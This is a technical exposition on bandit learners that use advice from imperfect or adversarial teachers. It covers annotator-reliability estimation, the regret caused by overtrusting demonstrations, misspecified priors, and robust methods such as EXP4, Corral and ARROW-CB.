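The argument is too strong. Because the errors in the $d$ components of ϑ are independent in the model, one environment provides $d$ observations of the error. The natural estimate of λ, one divided by the root mean square error, has infinite variance only when $d$ is 1 or 2. The mean square error, which estimates $1/\lambda^2$, has a relative standard error of 63% with five components and 10% with 200.

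This calculation requires the true rewards, and a learner that knows those no longer needs the teacher. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent across components. One misleading report can distort a teacher's view of many arms at once, so 200 components may contain only a few independent errors.

Having several environments solves the first difficulty, because the learner can use finished problems to judge the teacher in new ones. If a teacher never slips and has λ = 1, and each problem has two arms with a gap of 1, the teacher's favourite is the better arm in 76% of problems. After 100 finished problems, the standard error of this percentage is about 4 points, which puts λ between roughly 0.8 and 1.2. The estimate is useful only if the teacher knows as much about the next problem as it did about the earlier ones.

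A learner with several teachers in one environment can learn something about their λ values without seeing any true rewards. When two teachers' errors are independent, the difference between their beliefs about an arm has variance $1/\lambda_1^2+1/\lambda_2^2$. Two teachers give only this sum, but three teachers give three such sums, one per pair, which are enough to solve for all three values of λ if the learner can recover the teachers' beliefs.

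### Agreement among teachers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method based on agreement, which combines doctors' assessments of the same patients. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each doctor's error rates against those answers, revises the answers by giving more weight to accurate doctors, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to them.

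An example with three teachers and yes-or-no questions shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If teacher $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and errors are independent, teachers $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$a_{ij}=\tfrac12\big(1+(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)\big).$$

If three teachers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. A learner who knows only these agreement rates can calculate that $(2p_1-1)^2$ equals $0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$, so $p_1$ is 0.9 (or 0.1). The learner can recover all three accuracies this way without seeing any correct answers.

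Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, extends the idea to comparisons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give its formula as

$$P_k(i\succ j)=q_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$, σ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $q_k$ is the probability that annotator $k$ reports the preference that the scores generate instead of its reverse. The scores and the $q_k$ are fitted together. A $q_k$ of 0.5 describes a random annotator and a $q_k$ near zero a malicious one. This kind of unreliability differs from a low β. An annotator with $q_k=0.9$ makes mistakes in 10% of even the easiest comparisons, whereas a rater with any positive β becomes almost perfect once the gap is large enough.

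Agreement among teachers is not enough to tell which of them are right. In the example with three teachers, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Hosseini and colleagues study a model in which each teacher has a trust value α that multiplies the reward gap, as β does, but can be negative. They prove that comparisons determine the rewards and trust values up to a common scale and sign, provided that the comparisons connect all the items and the teachers' sets of comparisons overlap. Fixing the largest trust value at 1 or −1 settles the scale but not the sign. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value still leaves the model's predictions unchanged, which is the same reversal of goals and rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

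Their algorithm resolves the sign by a majority vote. It starts with all reward estimates at zero and equal trust in every teacher, so the majority determines the direction of the first update, and later updates reinforce it. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed the right way in 200 simulated runs, with four teachers per run and 256 labelled pairs per teacher.

| Teachers | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
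|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten teachers in every possible mixture, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered adversarial ones. When the numbers were equal, it did roughly as well as chance. When reliable teachers were the majority, an adversary's trust value was about −0.84, so its labels became useful evidence once reversed. An adversary that reversed only some of its answers at random ended with a trust value near or slightly above zero.

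Estimating competence from agreement can fail when teachers share errors, even if nobody is malicious. Suppose one teacher is right 90% of the time, and two others repeat the same source, which is right 60% of the time. The two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the good teacher on 58% of questions. The formula then assigns the two copies an accuracy of 100% and the good teacher 58%. Asking more questions makes the learner more confident in these wrong estimates.

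*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how such errors could arise in language model training, where distressed raters may share the working conditions that distort their judgments. It shows that averaging many labels can fail to remove such a systematic bias, which then carries over into the trained model. The parameter values are illustrative, so the size of the effect in real datasets is unknown.

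### Using rewards to judge the trainers

A learner that receives its own rewards can find out which side is right without counting votes. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* extends the Advise method, in which trainers label actions right or wrong, by estimating each trainer's probability $C$ of being correct. For a given action, the estimate is

$$C=\frac{P_1h^{+}+P_0h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}},$$

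where $h^+$ and $h^-$ count the trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels, $P_1$ is the current probability that the action is the best one, and $P_0=1-P_1$. If a trainer has given an action four "right" labels and one "wrong", the estimate is 0.74 when the learner is 90% sure that the action is best and 0.26 when it is 90% sure that it isn't.

$P_1$ depends on $C$, so an EM procedure updates the two in turn, starting from $C=0.5$. It also uses evidence about the action from the learner's own rewards. With two possible actions and no reward evidence, $P_1$ starts at one half and $C$ stays at 0.5, however many labels the learner receives. The method then averages the estimates over the situations the learner meets, giving more weight to those where it has more labels and larger learned values.

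The test was a Pac-Man game on a 5×5 grid, with a reward of 500 for clearing the board and a penalty of 500 for being caught. Eight simulated trainers had values of $C$ spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each commented on about a fifth of the actions. The estimates for all eight converged to the true values. The learner also earned more reward than both a learner without trainers and a learner that assumed $C=0.8$ for everybody. In separate runs with a single trainer, learning was about equally fast with $C=0.2$ and $C=0.8$.

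These trainers were ideal for the method because each had a constant error rate and made its errors independently. The method would assign a single average value of $C$ to a trainer who is reliable in most situations but consistently wrong in a few. The paper leaves separate estimates for groups of situations to future work.

### One number for a mixed population

Datasets for training language models often pool the answers of many raters, and the usual models fit all the answers with one reward function and one level of noise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models. The paper considers groups with different rewards, but the problem also appears when everyone has the same rewards and only β varies.

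Suppose half the raters guess (β = 0), the other half have β = 4, and three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2. For two neighbouring answers, the pooled raters prefer the better one 74% of the time, which is a log odds of 1.05. Log odds add up in a Bradley–Terry model, so the best answer should beat the worst with a log odds of 2.10, or 89% of the time. The actual figure is 75%, because half the raters are guessing. A single β fitted to the easy comparison, between best and worst, is therefore too low for the harder comparisons between neighbours, and changing the values of the three answers cannot remove the conflict.

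When raters' tastes also differ, the noise level can change which answer ranks highest. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three answers. The second answer has the highest average reward, but a pooled model ranks the first above it. Halving β, which makes the raters noisier, reverses that order even though their tastes stay the same.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward without information about who gave which label, however much data it has. But a little of this information helps, and their first correction needs only pairs of labels from the same person. In the example with β = 0 and β = 4, suppose each rater judges the same pair of neighbouring answers twice. The two judgments match 73% of the time, whereas in a uniform population with the same 74% preference they would match 62% of the time.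 The higher match rate shows that some raters are more consistent than others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result, that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

If each rater has a stable identifier, a system can estimate their parameters individually, but many raters supply too few labels for a good estimate. *PEBS* (2026) applies a standard remedy, empirical-Bayes shrinkage, to each rater's calibration. It pulls individual estimates towards the population average, and such methods generally pull hardest on the estimates with the least data. A rater with five labels would get almost the average estimate, while one with five thousand would largely keep their own. If most raters shared an error, it would shift the average, and shrinkage would pull the estimates for the better-informed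 minority towards that shifted average.

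## What happens when the teacher is trusted too much

In the two-world example, suppose arm A is the best, but a misinformed teacher believes B is and picks it ten times. A learner that assumes the teacher has β = 2 and exact knowledge multiplies the odds in favour of B by $e^2$ at each demonstration. It starts its first round with odds of $e^{20}$, about 485 million to 1, in favour of B. If the teacher always picks the arm it believes is best and has λ = 1, a learner with the correct model would have put the odds at only 3.2 to 1.

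Thompson sampling then picks B in almost every round. The learner predicts that B's rewards will average 1, but they average 0, so each pull lowers the log odds by 0.5 on average. The log odds take about 40 pulls, give or take 13, to fall from 20 to zero, and each pull adds 1 to the regret. The undecided rounds that follow bring total regret to about 42, compared with about 3 for a learner without a teacher.

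The damage grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, because each one adds 2 to the log-odds and takes four more pulls to undo. It hardly depends on the gap between the arms. If the gap is $g$, a demonstration adds $\beta g$ to the log-odds, while a pull removes $g^2/2$ and adds $g$ to the regret, so each overtrusted demonstration adds about $2\beta$ to the regret. With a gap of 0.5, recovery takes 80 pulls instead of 40, but each pull adds half as much regret.

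The harm is slightly smaller if the ten demonstrations include the rewards the teacher received for choosing B, because those rewards are evidence against the teacher's choices. They lower the log-odds by about 5, and the learner needs about 30 pulls of its own.

### When the wrong arm reveals nothing about the right one

This recovery is quick because every reward from B is also evidence about A. Suppose instead that B's average reward is 0.5 in both worlds, while A's is 1 in the real world and 0 in the other. The arms now differ by 0.5, so ten demonstrations of B give odds of only $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. But B's rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, so pulling B never changes those odds.

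Only a pull of A can change them, and the learner tries A about once in 22,000 rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it has a 96% chance of never trying A and losing 0.5 every round. Even after one pull of A, it typically waits another 13,000 rounds for the next. An eleventh demonstration would multiply the wait for the first pull by 2.7, whereas in the original example it added only four pulls.

In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) worked out how regret depends on $p$, the probability the learner assigns to the true world before the first round. For two arms and two possible worlds, they proved that the worst-case regret after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small and like $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to 1. The upper bounds assume that no single reward is overwhelming evidence for either world.

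The worst case for small $p$ has the structure just described, with a wrong arm that gives the same rewards in both worlds. At first the learner tries the informative arm in a fraction $p$ of the rounds, so it collects about $pT$ useful rewards. From these it cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than $1/\sqrt{pT}$. If the gap is about that size, the learner can keep losing that much per round for a large part of the run, for a total loss of roughly $T/\sqrt{pT}=\sqrt{T/p}$.

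These results establish how regret scales but give little indication of its size. With $p=0.001$ and 10,000 rounds, the proven lower bound is about 13, while the upper bound exceeds four million, far above the maximum possible regret. The simulations are more informative. With a gap of 0.05, 10,000 rounds and values of $p$ from 0.001 to 0.1, average regret over 2,000 runs rose almost in proportion to $\sqrt{1/p}$, so reducing the learner's initial belief in the truth to a quarter of its value roughly doubled the regret. The pattern was similar with five possible worlds.

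Unlucky rewards are less of a danger to the learner than a bad starting belief. Liu and Li show that as the learner gathers rewards, the expected value of one divided by the probability it currently assigns to the real world stays constant. A learner that starts at 50% therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 5%. Liu and Li conjecture that no other algorithm has better worst-case bounds for any value of $p$, at least with two arms and two worlds.

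Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any number of arms and any pair of priors. They measure the error by the total-variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong prior and the right one give to the same event. If the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting from the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

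$$2T^2\delta.$$

The proof compares the two learners round by round. On average, the probability that they choose differently in a given round is at most 2δ, so the probability that their histories ever separate is at most $2T\delta$. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by as much as 1 in every round. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound is not overly pessimistic by constructing cases, with many more arms than rounds, in which the loss reaches about a quarter of it.

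The bound is small for small mistakes over short runs. If a learner assumes β = 2.1 when the teacher's true value is 2, δ is about 0.01 after one demonstration, and the learner loses at most about 2 over ten rounds. But no learner can lose more than $T$ over $T$ rounds, so the bound is informative only when δ is below $1/(2T)$, which is 0.005 for 100 rounds. After the ten misread demonstrations, δ is about 0.24, which gives a bound of 4,800 for 100 rounds, although the learner can lose at most 100.

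Short tasks don't give a learner time to recover. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments, a learner faced a long series of six-armed bandits that lasted ten rounds each. One version of the learner estimated each arm's average reward from earlier bandits but treated the arms as independent, although they came in two correlated groups. Its reward levelled off well below that of a learner with the correct prior. A version that also estimated the correlations performed almost as well as the learner with the correct prior.

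### A learner that takes the teacher for perfect

Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse the extreme form of overtrust. Their learner sees the teacher's rewards without the arms that produced them, and it assumes that every reward came from the best arm. Given enough data, it settles on the world whose best arm would most closely reproduce the teacher's overall mix of rewards. "Closely" here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood that a forecaster loses by using the wrong distribution. Call the share of rewards that do not come from the best arm $f$. (The paper uses ε for this share in one place and for the share of good rewards in others.)

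In a small example of how the outcome depends on $f$, every reward is a success or a failure. In the real world, A is the best arm and succeeds 80% of the time, while in the false world, B is the best arm and succeeds 60% of the time. A share $f$ of the rewards a hostile teacher passes on are false and succeed 60% of the time, so the learner sees an overall success rate of $0.8-0.2f$. The false world fits the data better than the real one once that rate falls below 70.7%, which happens when $f$ exceeds about 47%.

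With no false rewards, each reward adds 0.092 on average to the log-odds for the real world. At $f=40\%$ it adds 0.013, so the learner still finds the truth but needs seven times as much data. At $f=50\%$ it subtracts 0.007, and after 1,000 rewards the odds are typically about 700 to 1 against the truth. More data from the same teacher make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the general condition under which this happens, although they print the inequality backwards.

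They say that a teacher who makes occasional honest errors merely slows the learner down, and note that the effect depends on the problem. The small case shows why. Suppose an honest teacher sometimes slips and picks B, which succeeds only 30% of the time in the real world. The overall success rate reaches 70.7% when just 19% of the choices are slips. This teacher does more harm than the hostile one at the same $f$, because its errors happen to make the other world look like the real one.

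Random errors were less dangerous in the experiments. Jarne Ornia and colleagues repeated their test, this time with imperfect teachers, on 500 worlds of 50 arms with differing reward distributions.

- The mistaken teacher took a share $f$ of its rewards from randomly chosen wrong arms. Even when all of its rewards were wrong, the learner did no worse than without a teacher. At lower values of $f$, its regret per round still fell to zero, but more slowly than with a perfect teacher.
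- The hostile teacher took its false rewards from the best arm of a misleading world. When most of its rewards were false, the learner did worse than without a teacher. When few were, its regret per round still reached zero.

The paper plots these results but does not report the threshold's value. The mild effect of random errors is probably due partly to the experiment's design. Every reward distribution was a uniform distribution with some noise added, so a mixture of rewards from 49 wrong arms is close to uniform and favours no particular world.

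The failure was much worse in another experiment, in which the teacher chose among 20 arms, picking the best one half the time and a random one otherwise. In each round, the learner could process either the teacher's reward or its own. The best arm in the actual environment always gave the same reward. A learner that trusted the teacher had high regret throughout, while one that also inferred how the teacher chose its arms came to rely on its own data.

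Bayes' rule explains how so many errors could do such lasting harm. If the best arm always gives a reward of 2, a learner that believes every reward comes from the best arm will assign the true environment a probability of exactly zero the first time it sees a reward of 3, and no later evidence can raise that probability. In a problem like this, the learner will eventually rule out the true environment whenever $f$ is above zero. A learner whose teacher model allows for errors avoids this, even if the model gets their frequency badly wrong.

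### What the robustness tests cover

The demonstration and preference papers report more encouraging results. Hao and colleagues tested informed Thompson sampling with ten demonstrations and 1,000 rounds, and deliberately gave the learner a wrong model of the teacher in three ways.

1. The teacher followed the ε-greedy rule, while the learner assumed the softmax rule.
2. The learner assumed values of β from 1 to 20 when the true value was 10.
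3. The learner assumed a wrong λ. The paper gives the true λ as 0.1 and the assumed values as 0 to 1, but these are probably values of 1/λ, which is what its other experiments vary.

In every case, the informed learner had much lower regret than both a learner without demonstrations and one that used only the rewards from the demonstrations. Its regret rose as the assumed β or λ moved away from the true value.

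Agnihotri and colleagues ran similar tests of warmPref-PS with 20 comparisons and 100 rounds. In one, the rater always preferred the arm it believed better, but the learner assumed it would sometimes slip. In the others, the learner assumed the wrong value for β (truly 10) or λ (truly 1,000). The algorithm again beat the methods it was compared with, but its margin shrank as the error grew. These averages, too, come from only five runs.

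These tests all use a good teacher. With β = 10, a fully informed teacher picks the better of two arms 99.3% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A learner that assumes β = 20 expects 99.995%, so it is overconfident about an answer that is nearly always right. Overconfidence in a right answer does no harm, so these tests can hardly reveal the danger of overtrust.

Some of the tests could only show the effects of trusting the teacher too little. A rater who never makes mistakes is more reliable than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A rater with λ = 1,000 has beliefs that are off by only about 0.001, so overestimating λ makes almost no difference, and any serious error must be an underestimate. If the values in Hao and colleagues' third test are indeed 1/λ, the teacher's beliefs there were off by about 0.1, while the learner's assumptions ranged from perfect knowledge to an error of 1, so most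 of that range also represents too little trust.

Neither paper tested a hostile teacher, but the two-world example suggests how much harm one could do. At β = 10, a learner that assumes the teacher has exact knowledge would need about $2\beta = 20$ pulls to undo each demonstration of the wrong arm, or about 200 pulls for ten demonstrations. Twenty comparisons from a rater who always reverses the truth would take about 400 pulls to undo, so a learner with 100 rounds would choose the wrong arm in essentially all of them.

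The tests also left out large data sets from teachers with mistaken beliefs, who are probably more common than hostile teachers. A wrong λ has limited effect with ten demonstrations, because the learner cannot infer the teacher's beliefs in much detail from so few. With thousands, it can, and it then gives those beliefs as much weight as $\lambda^2$ rewards from each arm, where λ is the value it assumes. If the teacher's true λ is 1, a single pull of an arm should weigh as much as the teacher's opinion of it. A learner that assumes λ = 100, the default in the tests of warmPref-PS, would need 10,000 pulls to reach the same balance.

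### Too much trust compared with too little

A learner can also make the mistake of ignoring a teacher who knows better. The table compares the total regret from both mistakes over a long run in the two-world example. The teacher never slips, has λ = 1, gives ten demonstrations and chooses the right arm 76% of the time.

| Learner's model of the teacher | Teacher right | Teacher wrong | Average |
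|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the teacher | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct model | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| β = 2, exact knowledge | 0.0 | 42 | 10 |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the teacher repeats an arbitrary arm | 0.2 | 11 | 2.7 |

Compared with using the correct model, ignoring the teacher adds 0.6 to average regret, and trusting it too much adds nearly 8. Complete trust beats ignoring the teacher only if the teacher is right more than 93% of the time. With 100 demonstrations, that threshold rises to over 99% and the overtrusting learner's average regret rises to nearly 100, while the other averages in the first two rows stay the same.

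The comparison comes out this way partly because the example is so easy that a learner hardly needs help. A learner that trusts its teacher too little can never do worse than one with no teacher, but in a hard problem a learner with no teacher may miss almost all the reward, as happened in Tang and colleagues' 25-state RiverSwim. Hao and colleagues' partially informed learner, which in effect assumes β = 0, also trusts its teacher too little, though on a smaller scale.

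A learner that gathers its own data quickly loses little by being cautious about its teacher. In the *ParetoBandit* routing system, priors built from past data reduced regret by 9% to 37% compared with a cold start, though the smallest reduction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Leaving the priors out did not harm long-run performance, but it made the system less predictable. Under tight budgets, the standard deviation of regret between runs was 41.8 without the priors and 4.6 with them.

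The last row of the table suggests that a learner can avoid the worst losses without an accurate model of the teacher. The learner in that row assumes the same careful, fully informed teacher as in the row above, but allows a 1% chance that the teacher has fixed on an arm for reasons unrelated to the rewards. After ten demonstrations of B, its odds in favor of B are about 57 to 1 instead of 485 million to 1, and it recovers in about eight pulls instead of 40. An unbroken run of B is evidence against the assumed model, since a teacher with β = 2 should choose the worse arm 12% of the time. After 100 demonstrations of B without a single A, this learner would conclude that the teacher was choosing B regardless of the rewards and return to nearly even odds.

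## Methods that do not model the teacher

A learner can use a teacher's advice without modelling how the teacher errs. It can track the results of following the advice and rely on a guarantee that limits its loss for any teacher, including a careless, misinformed or hostile one. The guarantee does not depend on β or λ, so it holds even if either value is wrong.

### EXP4: scoring the advisers

The classic method of this kind is EXP4, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. Several advisers each recommend an arm in every round, and the arm the learner chooses brings a loss between 0 and 1 (a reward of 0.7 counts as a loss of 0.3). The learner initially gives all advisers equal weight. Each round has four steps.

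1. For each arm, the learner adds up the weights of the advisers who recommend it. The total is the probability of choosing that arm.
2. It draws an arm with those probabilities and observes the loss.
3. It divides the loss by the probability of the arm it drew and charges the result to every adviser who recommended that arm. It charges the other advisers nothing.
4. It multiplies each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta c}$, where $c$ is the charge and η is a fixed learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

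Suppose two of three advisers recommend A and the third recommends B, all with equal weight. The learner draws B, which has a probability of 1/3, and suffers a loss of 1. It divides the loss by that probability and assigns the third adviser an estimated loss of 3. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, that adviser's weight falls from 33% to 27%.

The division in step 3 makes up for the losses the learner does not see. The learner would draw B in only a third of such rounds, so recording a loss of 3 each time averages out to the true loss of 1. Without the division, an adviser the learner often followed would build up more recorded loss than an equally good one it rarely followed.

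Seldin proves a regret bound for the simpler case where the learner sees every adviser's loss. The proof follows the sum of the weights before rescaling. The sum shrinks as the learner's losses mount, but it can never fall below the weight of the best adviser, and this limits how far the learner can fall behind that adviser. In EXP4 the charges can be much larger than 1, and their average square can reach $K$, the number of arms. With $N$ advisers and $T$ rounds, the same proof then gives

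$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}KT,$$

which is $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$ for the best choice of η. With ten arms, 20 advisers and 100,000 rounds, this is about 2,450, or 0.024 per round. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the losses and the advice.

*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that, without assumptions about the advisers, every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. This matches an upper bound from 2014 and refutes a 2016 conjecture that a slightly lower rate was possible.

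Their proof sorts the arms into pairs and gives each pair its own group of advisers. In every round, one arm of each pair has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. All the advisers guess at random except one, who is right with probability $1/2+\epsilon$. Pulling an arm reveals both losses in its pair but nothing about the other pairs. The learner needs about $\ln n/\epsilon^2$ rounds to find out whether a group of $n$ advisers contains the good one, so searching all the groups takes about $K\ln n/\epsilon^2$ rounds. If $\epsilon$ is just small enough that the search would take more than the $T$ rounds available, the learner loses about $\epsilon$ in each round, which gives the stated rate.

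An earlier proof covered only learners that choose an arm without looking at the current round's advice. Chase and colleagues removed this restriction by using an adversary that repeats a group's advice until the learner pulls one of that group's arms. The learner therefore cannot learn about one group while pulling another group's arms.

### The best adviser may be a poor one

EXP4's regret is relative to the best adviser, not the best arm. If its only adviser is a misinformed teacher who always recommends the wrong arm, EXP4 follows that teacher in every round and still has zero regret.

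With several teachers the problem is less extreme but still serious. When there are fewer teachers than arms, the number of teachers $N$ replaces the number of arms $K$ in the bound, so with three teachers, a thousand arms and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 810. But if the best teacher's recommendations are worse than the best arm by 0.1 per round, that adds 10,000 to the regret relative to the best arm.

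One remedy is to add an artificial adviser for each arm that always recommends that arm, so that the best adviser is at least as good as the best arm. But this raises the bound in this example from 810 to about 37,000, which removes nearly all the benefit of using the teachers.

Aiming only to match the teacher can make sense in a short run. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses the policy that produced the old data as a second benchmark, and compares UCB with a cautious method that picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose one arm has 1,000 records averaging 0.7, another has two records averaging 0.6, and ten rounds remain. UCB would try the second arm, while the cautious method would stay with the first. When the data are uneven and the run is short compared with the amount of data, the cautious method does better on both benchmarks.

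### Corral: adding a learner to the advisers

A simpler way to protect against poor teachers is to add an ordinary bandit algorithm to the list of advisers. However, the algorithm needs data to improve, and it gets data only when the master (the method that combines the advisers) follows its suggestions. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* that an algorithm that starts by exploring will perform poorly at first, and the master will give it less weight. It may then never get enough data to become good.

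"Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms" proves that no master algorithm can always perform nearly as well as the best of the algorithms it combines. In its counterexample, one of two algorithms has constant regret when it runs alone, yet any master that combines the two has regret proportional to the number of rounds, $T$. The paper therefore requires each algorithm to be stable, meaning that its regret grows at most in proportion to the scale of the losses it receives. Those losses can be large because the master divides them by small probabilities.

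Corral, a master algorithm that chooses among other bandit algorithms, abandons a poorly performing one more slowly than EXP4 does. Suppose there are two algorithms, and the total estimated loss of one, multiplied by the learning rate η, exceeds that of the other by 10. EXP4's exponential weights would choose the worse one about once in 22,000 rounds. Corral would still choose it about once in 11 rounds, because its rule makes the inverse of the probability grow only linearly with the losses. Corral also raises the learning rate for an algorithm whose probability has become very small, so that the algorithm can regain weight quickly if it improves.

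For $M$ stable algorithms, Corral's regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{MT}+M R(T)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $R(T)$ is the regret that the algorithm it is compared with would have if run alone. The user has to set the learning rate to suit $R(T)$, so Corral cannot match a very good algorithm and a mediocre one equally well with the same setting.

One application in the paper is to run several Thompson samplers with different priors. For example, one prior could rely on the teacher and another could ignore it. The paper gives a regret of order $\sqrt{MTK}\,H$ if one of the priors is correct and leaves an entropy of $H$ about the best arm. The factor $H$ should be $1+H$, because the general theorem behind this bound still contributes $\sqrt{MTK}$ when $H$ is near zero. At this learning rate, combining the samplers therefore adds regret even if one prior identifies the best arm.

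*Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) gives a regret bound over $T$ rounds that grows only with powers of $\ln T$ when there is a clear gap between the algorithms' best arms. But its leading factor is $(\ln T)^5$, which is about 200,000 for 100,000 rounds, so the bound at that length exceeds the largest possible regret.

### When a hint is free

These methods all give up some performance in exchange for protection against a bad teacher. The loss is easiest to see when the teacher's only help is a hint that names one arm.

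Suppose the learner wants to keep its regret relative to the hinted arm below $R_h$. If that arm is better than each of the other $K-1$ by Δ, the learner can pull the others only about $R_h/\Delta$ times in total, or $R_h/(K\Delta)$ times each. Detecting an arm that is better than the hinted one by Δ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls. If Δ is below $K/R_h$, the learner cannot pull each arm that often, so it can miss a better arm and incur regret of up to about $\Delta T\approx KT/R_h$ relative to that arm over the run. The product of the two regrets is therefore at least on the order of $KT$.

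*Leveraging Initial Hints for Free in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues, 2022) reports Lattimore's 2015 proof that this is the exact rate for unrelated arms. Ignoring constants, a learner with ten arms and 100,000 rounds could have a regret of 1,000 both against the hint and in the worst case. Reducing its regret against the hint to 100 would raise its worst-case regret to 10,000.

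Cutkosky and colleagues found a setting where the learner can benefit from a good hint without being harmed by a bad one. The arms are all the points of a ball in $d$ dimensions, so the learner can choose a point very close to the hint. If the hint is right, moving a small distance $p$ away from it lowers the reward by only about $p^2$, because the reward is flat around its maximum. If the hint is wrong, the same move can change the reward in proportion to $p$, which is much easier to detect.

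Their algorithm alternates between the hint and a nearby point at a distance of about $T^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 rounds. From the difference in reward it estimates $r_h$, the amount per round by which the hint falls short of the best arm. If $r_h$ is small the algorithm keeps playing the hint, and otherwise it switches to a standard linear bandit algorithm. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

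$$\min\{r_hT+\sqrt T,\; d\sqrt T\}.$$

For $d=10$ and 10,000 rounds, total regret is about 200 if following the hint incurs a regret of 0.01 per round. If following it incurs 0.5 per round, total regret is about 1,000, the same as with no hint. Combining the hint with a standard algorithm through a general master algorithm such as Corral would give a total regret of about $d^2\sqrt T$, or 10,000, if the hint is bad.

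The trade-off remains, since the product of the two regrets is still about $dT$. With $d$ unrelated arms, reducing the regret against the hint to $\sqrt T$ raises the worst-case regret from $\sqrt{dT}$ to $d\sqrt T$. On the ball, a learner without a hint already has a worst-case regret of $d\sqrt T$, so using the hint does not increase it. The result does not apply to a fixed list of separate treatments or films, where there may be no other arm close to the hinted one to try.

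Even when the action set is a ball, only a very good hint is useful. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that a hint with regret of about $d/\sqrt T$ per round, or 0.1 in this example, cannot improve on the worst-case rate.

### Weighting records by how well they work

Many teachers leave labelled examples instead of giving advice in every round. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) studies problems where each round comes with a description of the situation, such as a user's profile. For example, editors might label the best article for some users in advance, though the users may disagree with those labels. The live system records only how long each user reads the article it chose.

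Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ARROW-CB, tries several weightings of the two sources side by side. For each weight λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to knowledgeability), it finds the policy π that minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{live rounds}}\hat c(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{teacher's examples}}c(\pi),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the policy's choice and $\hat c$ is the cost divided by the probability of that choice, as in EXP4. A weight of 0 uses only the teacher's examples, and a weight of 1 ignores them. After each round, ARROW-CB switches to the weight whose policies have had the lowest estimated cost on live data so far. It also makes a small share ε of its choices at random, so that it keeps collecting evidence about all the options.

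When the teacher is reliable, its examples should get a very high weight because they show the loss for every option. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one such example is worth about $K/\epsilon$ live rounds. With ten options ($K = 10$) and 1.25% of choices made at random ($\epsilon = 0.0125$), that is 800 rounds.

ARROW-CB was tested in simulations on 524 classification datasets, with teachers who were accurate, random, always one class off, or prone to giving the most common label. It was the only method that was best or close to best in all conditions. A policy that used only the teacher's labels did better when those labels were accurate, and a learner that ignored them did better when they were always wrong. Choosing among eight weights for the teacher's examples worked better than choosing between 0 and 1, which suggests that a mediocre teacher's examples are worth keeping at a reduced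 weight.

ARROW-CB does not need to know in advance how biased the teacher is, but its guarantee is weak. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) shows that in an ordinary bandit, ARROW-CB's regret bound is at least on the order of $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten arms and 100,000 rounds, that is about 4,600, compared with 1,000 for the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate of good algorithms that ignore the teacher.

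### Why the learner needs a limit on the bias

Cheung and Lyu prove that no learner can use old data to beat UCB when the data are accurate and still match UCB when they are misleading, unless it knows something about how biased the data could be.

The argument compares two worlds with identical old data. Suppose the data show that arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by 0.05. In world P this is still true, but in world Q arm 2 is now better by 0.05. The run lasts 100,000 rounds, and rewards have a variance of 1.

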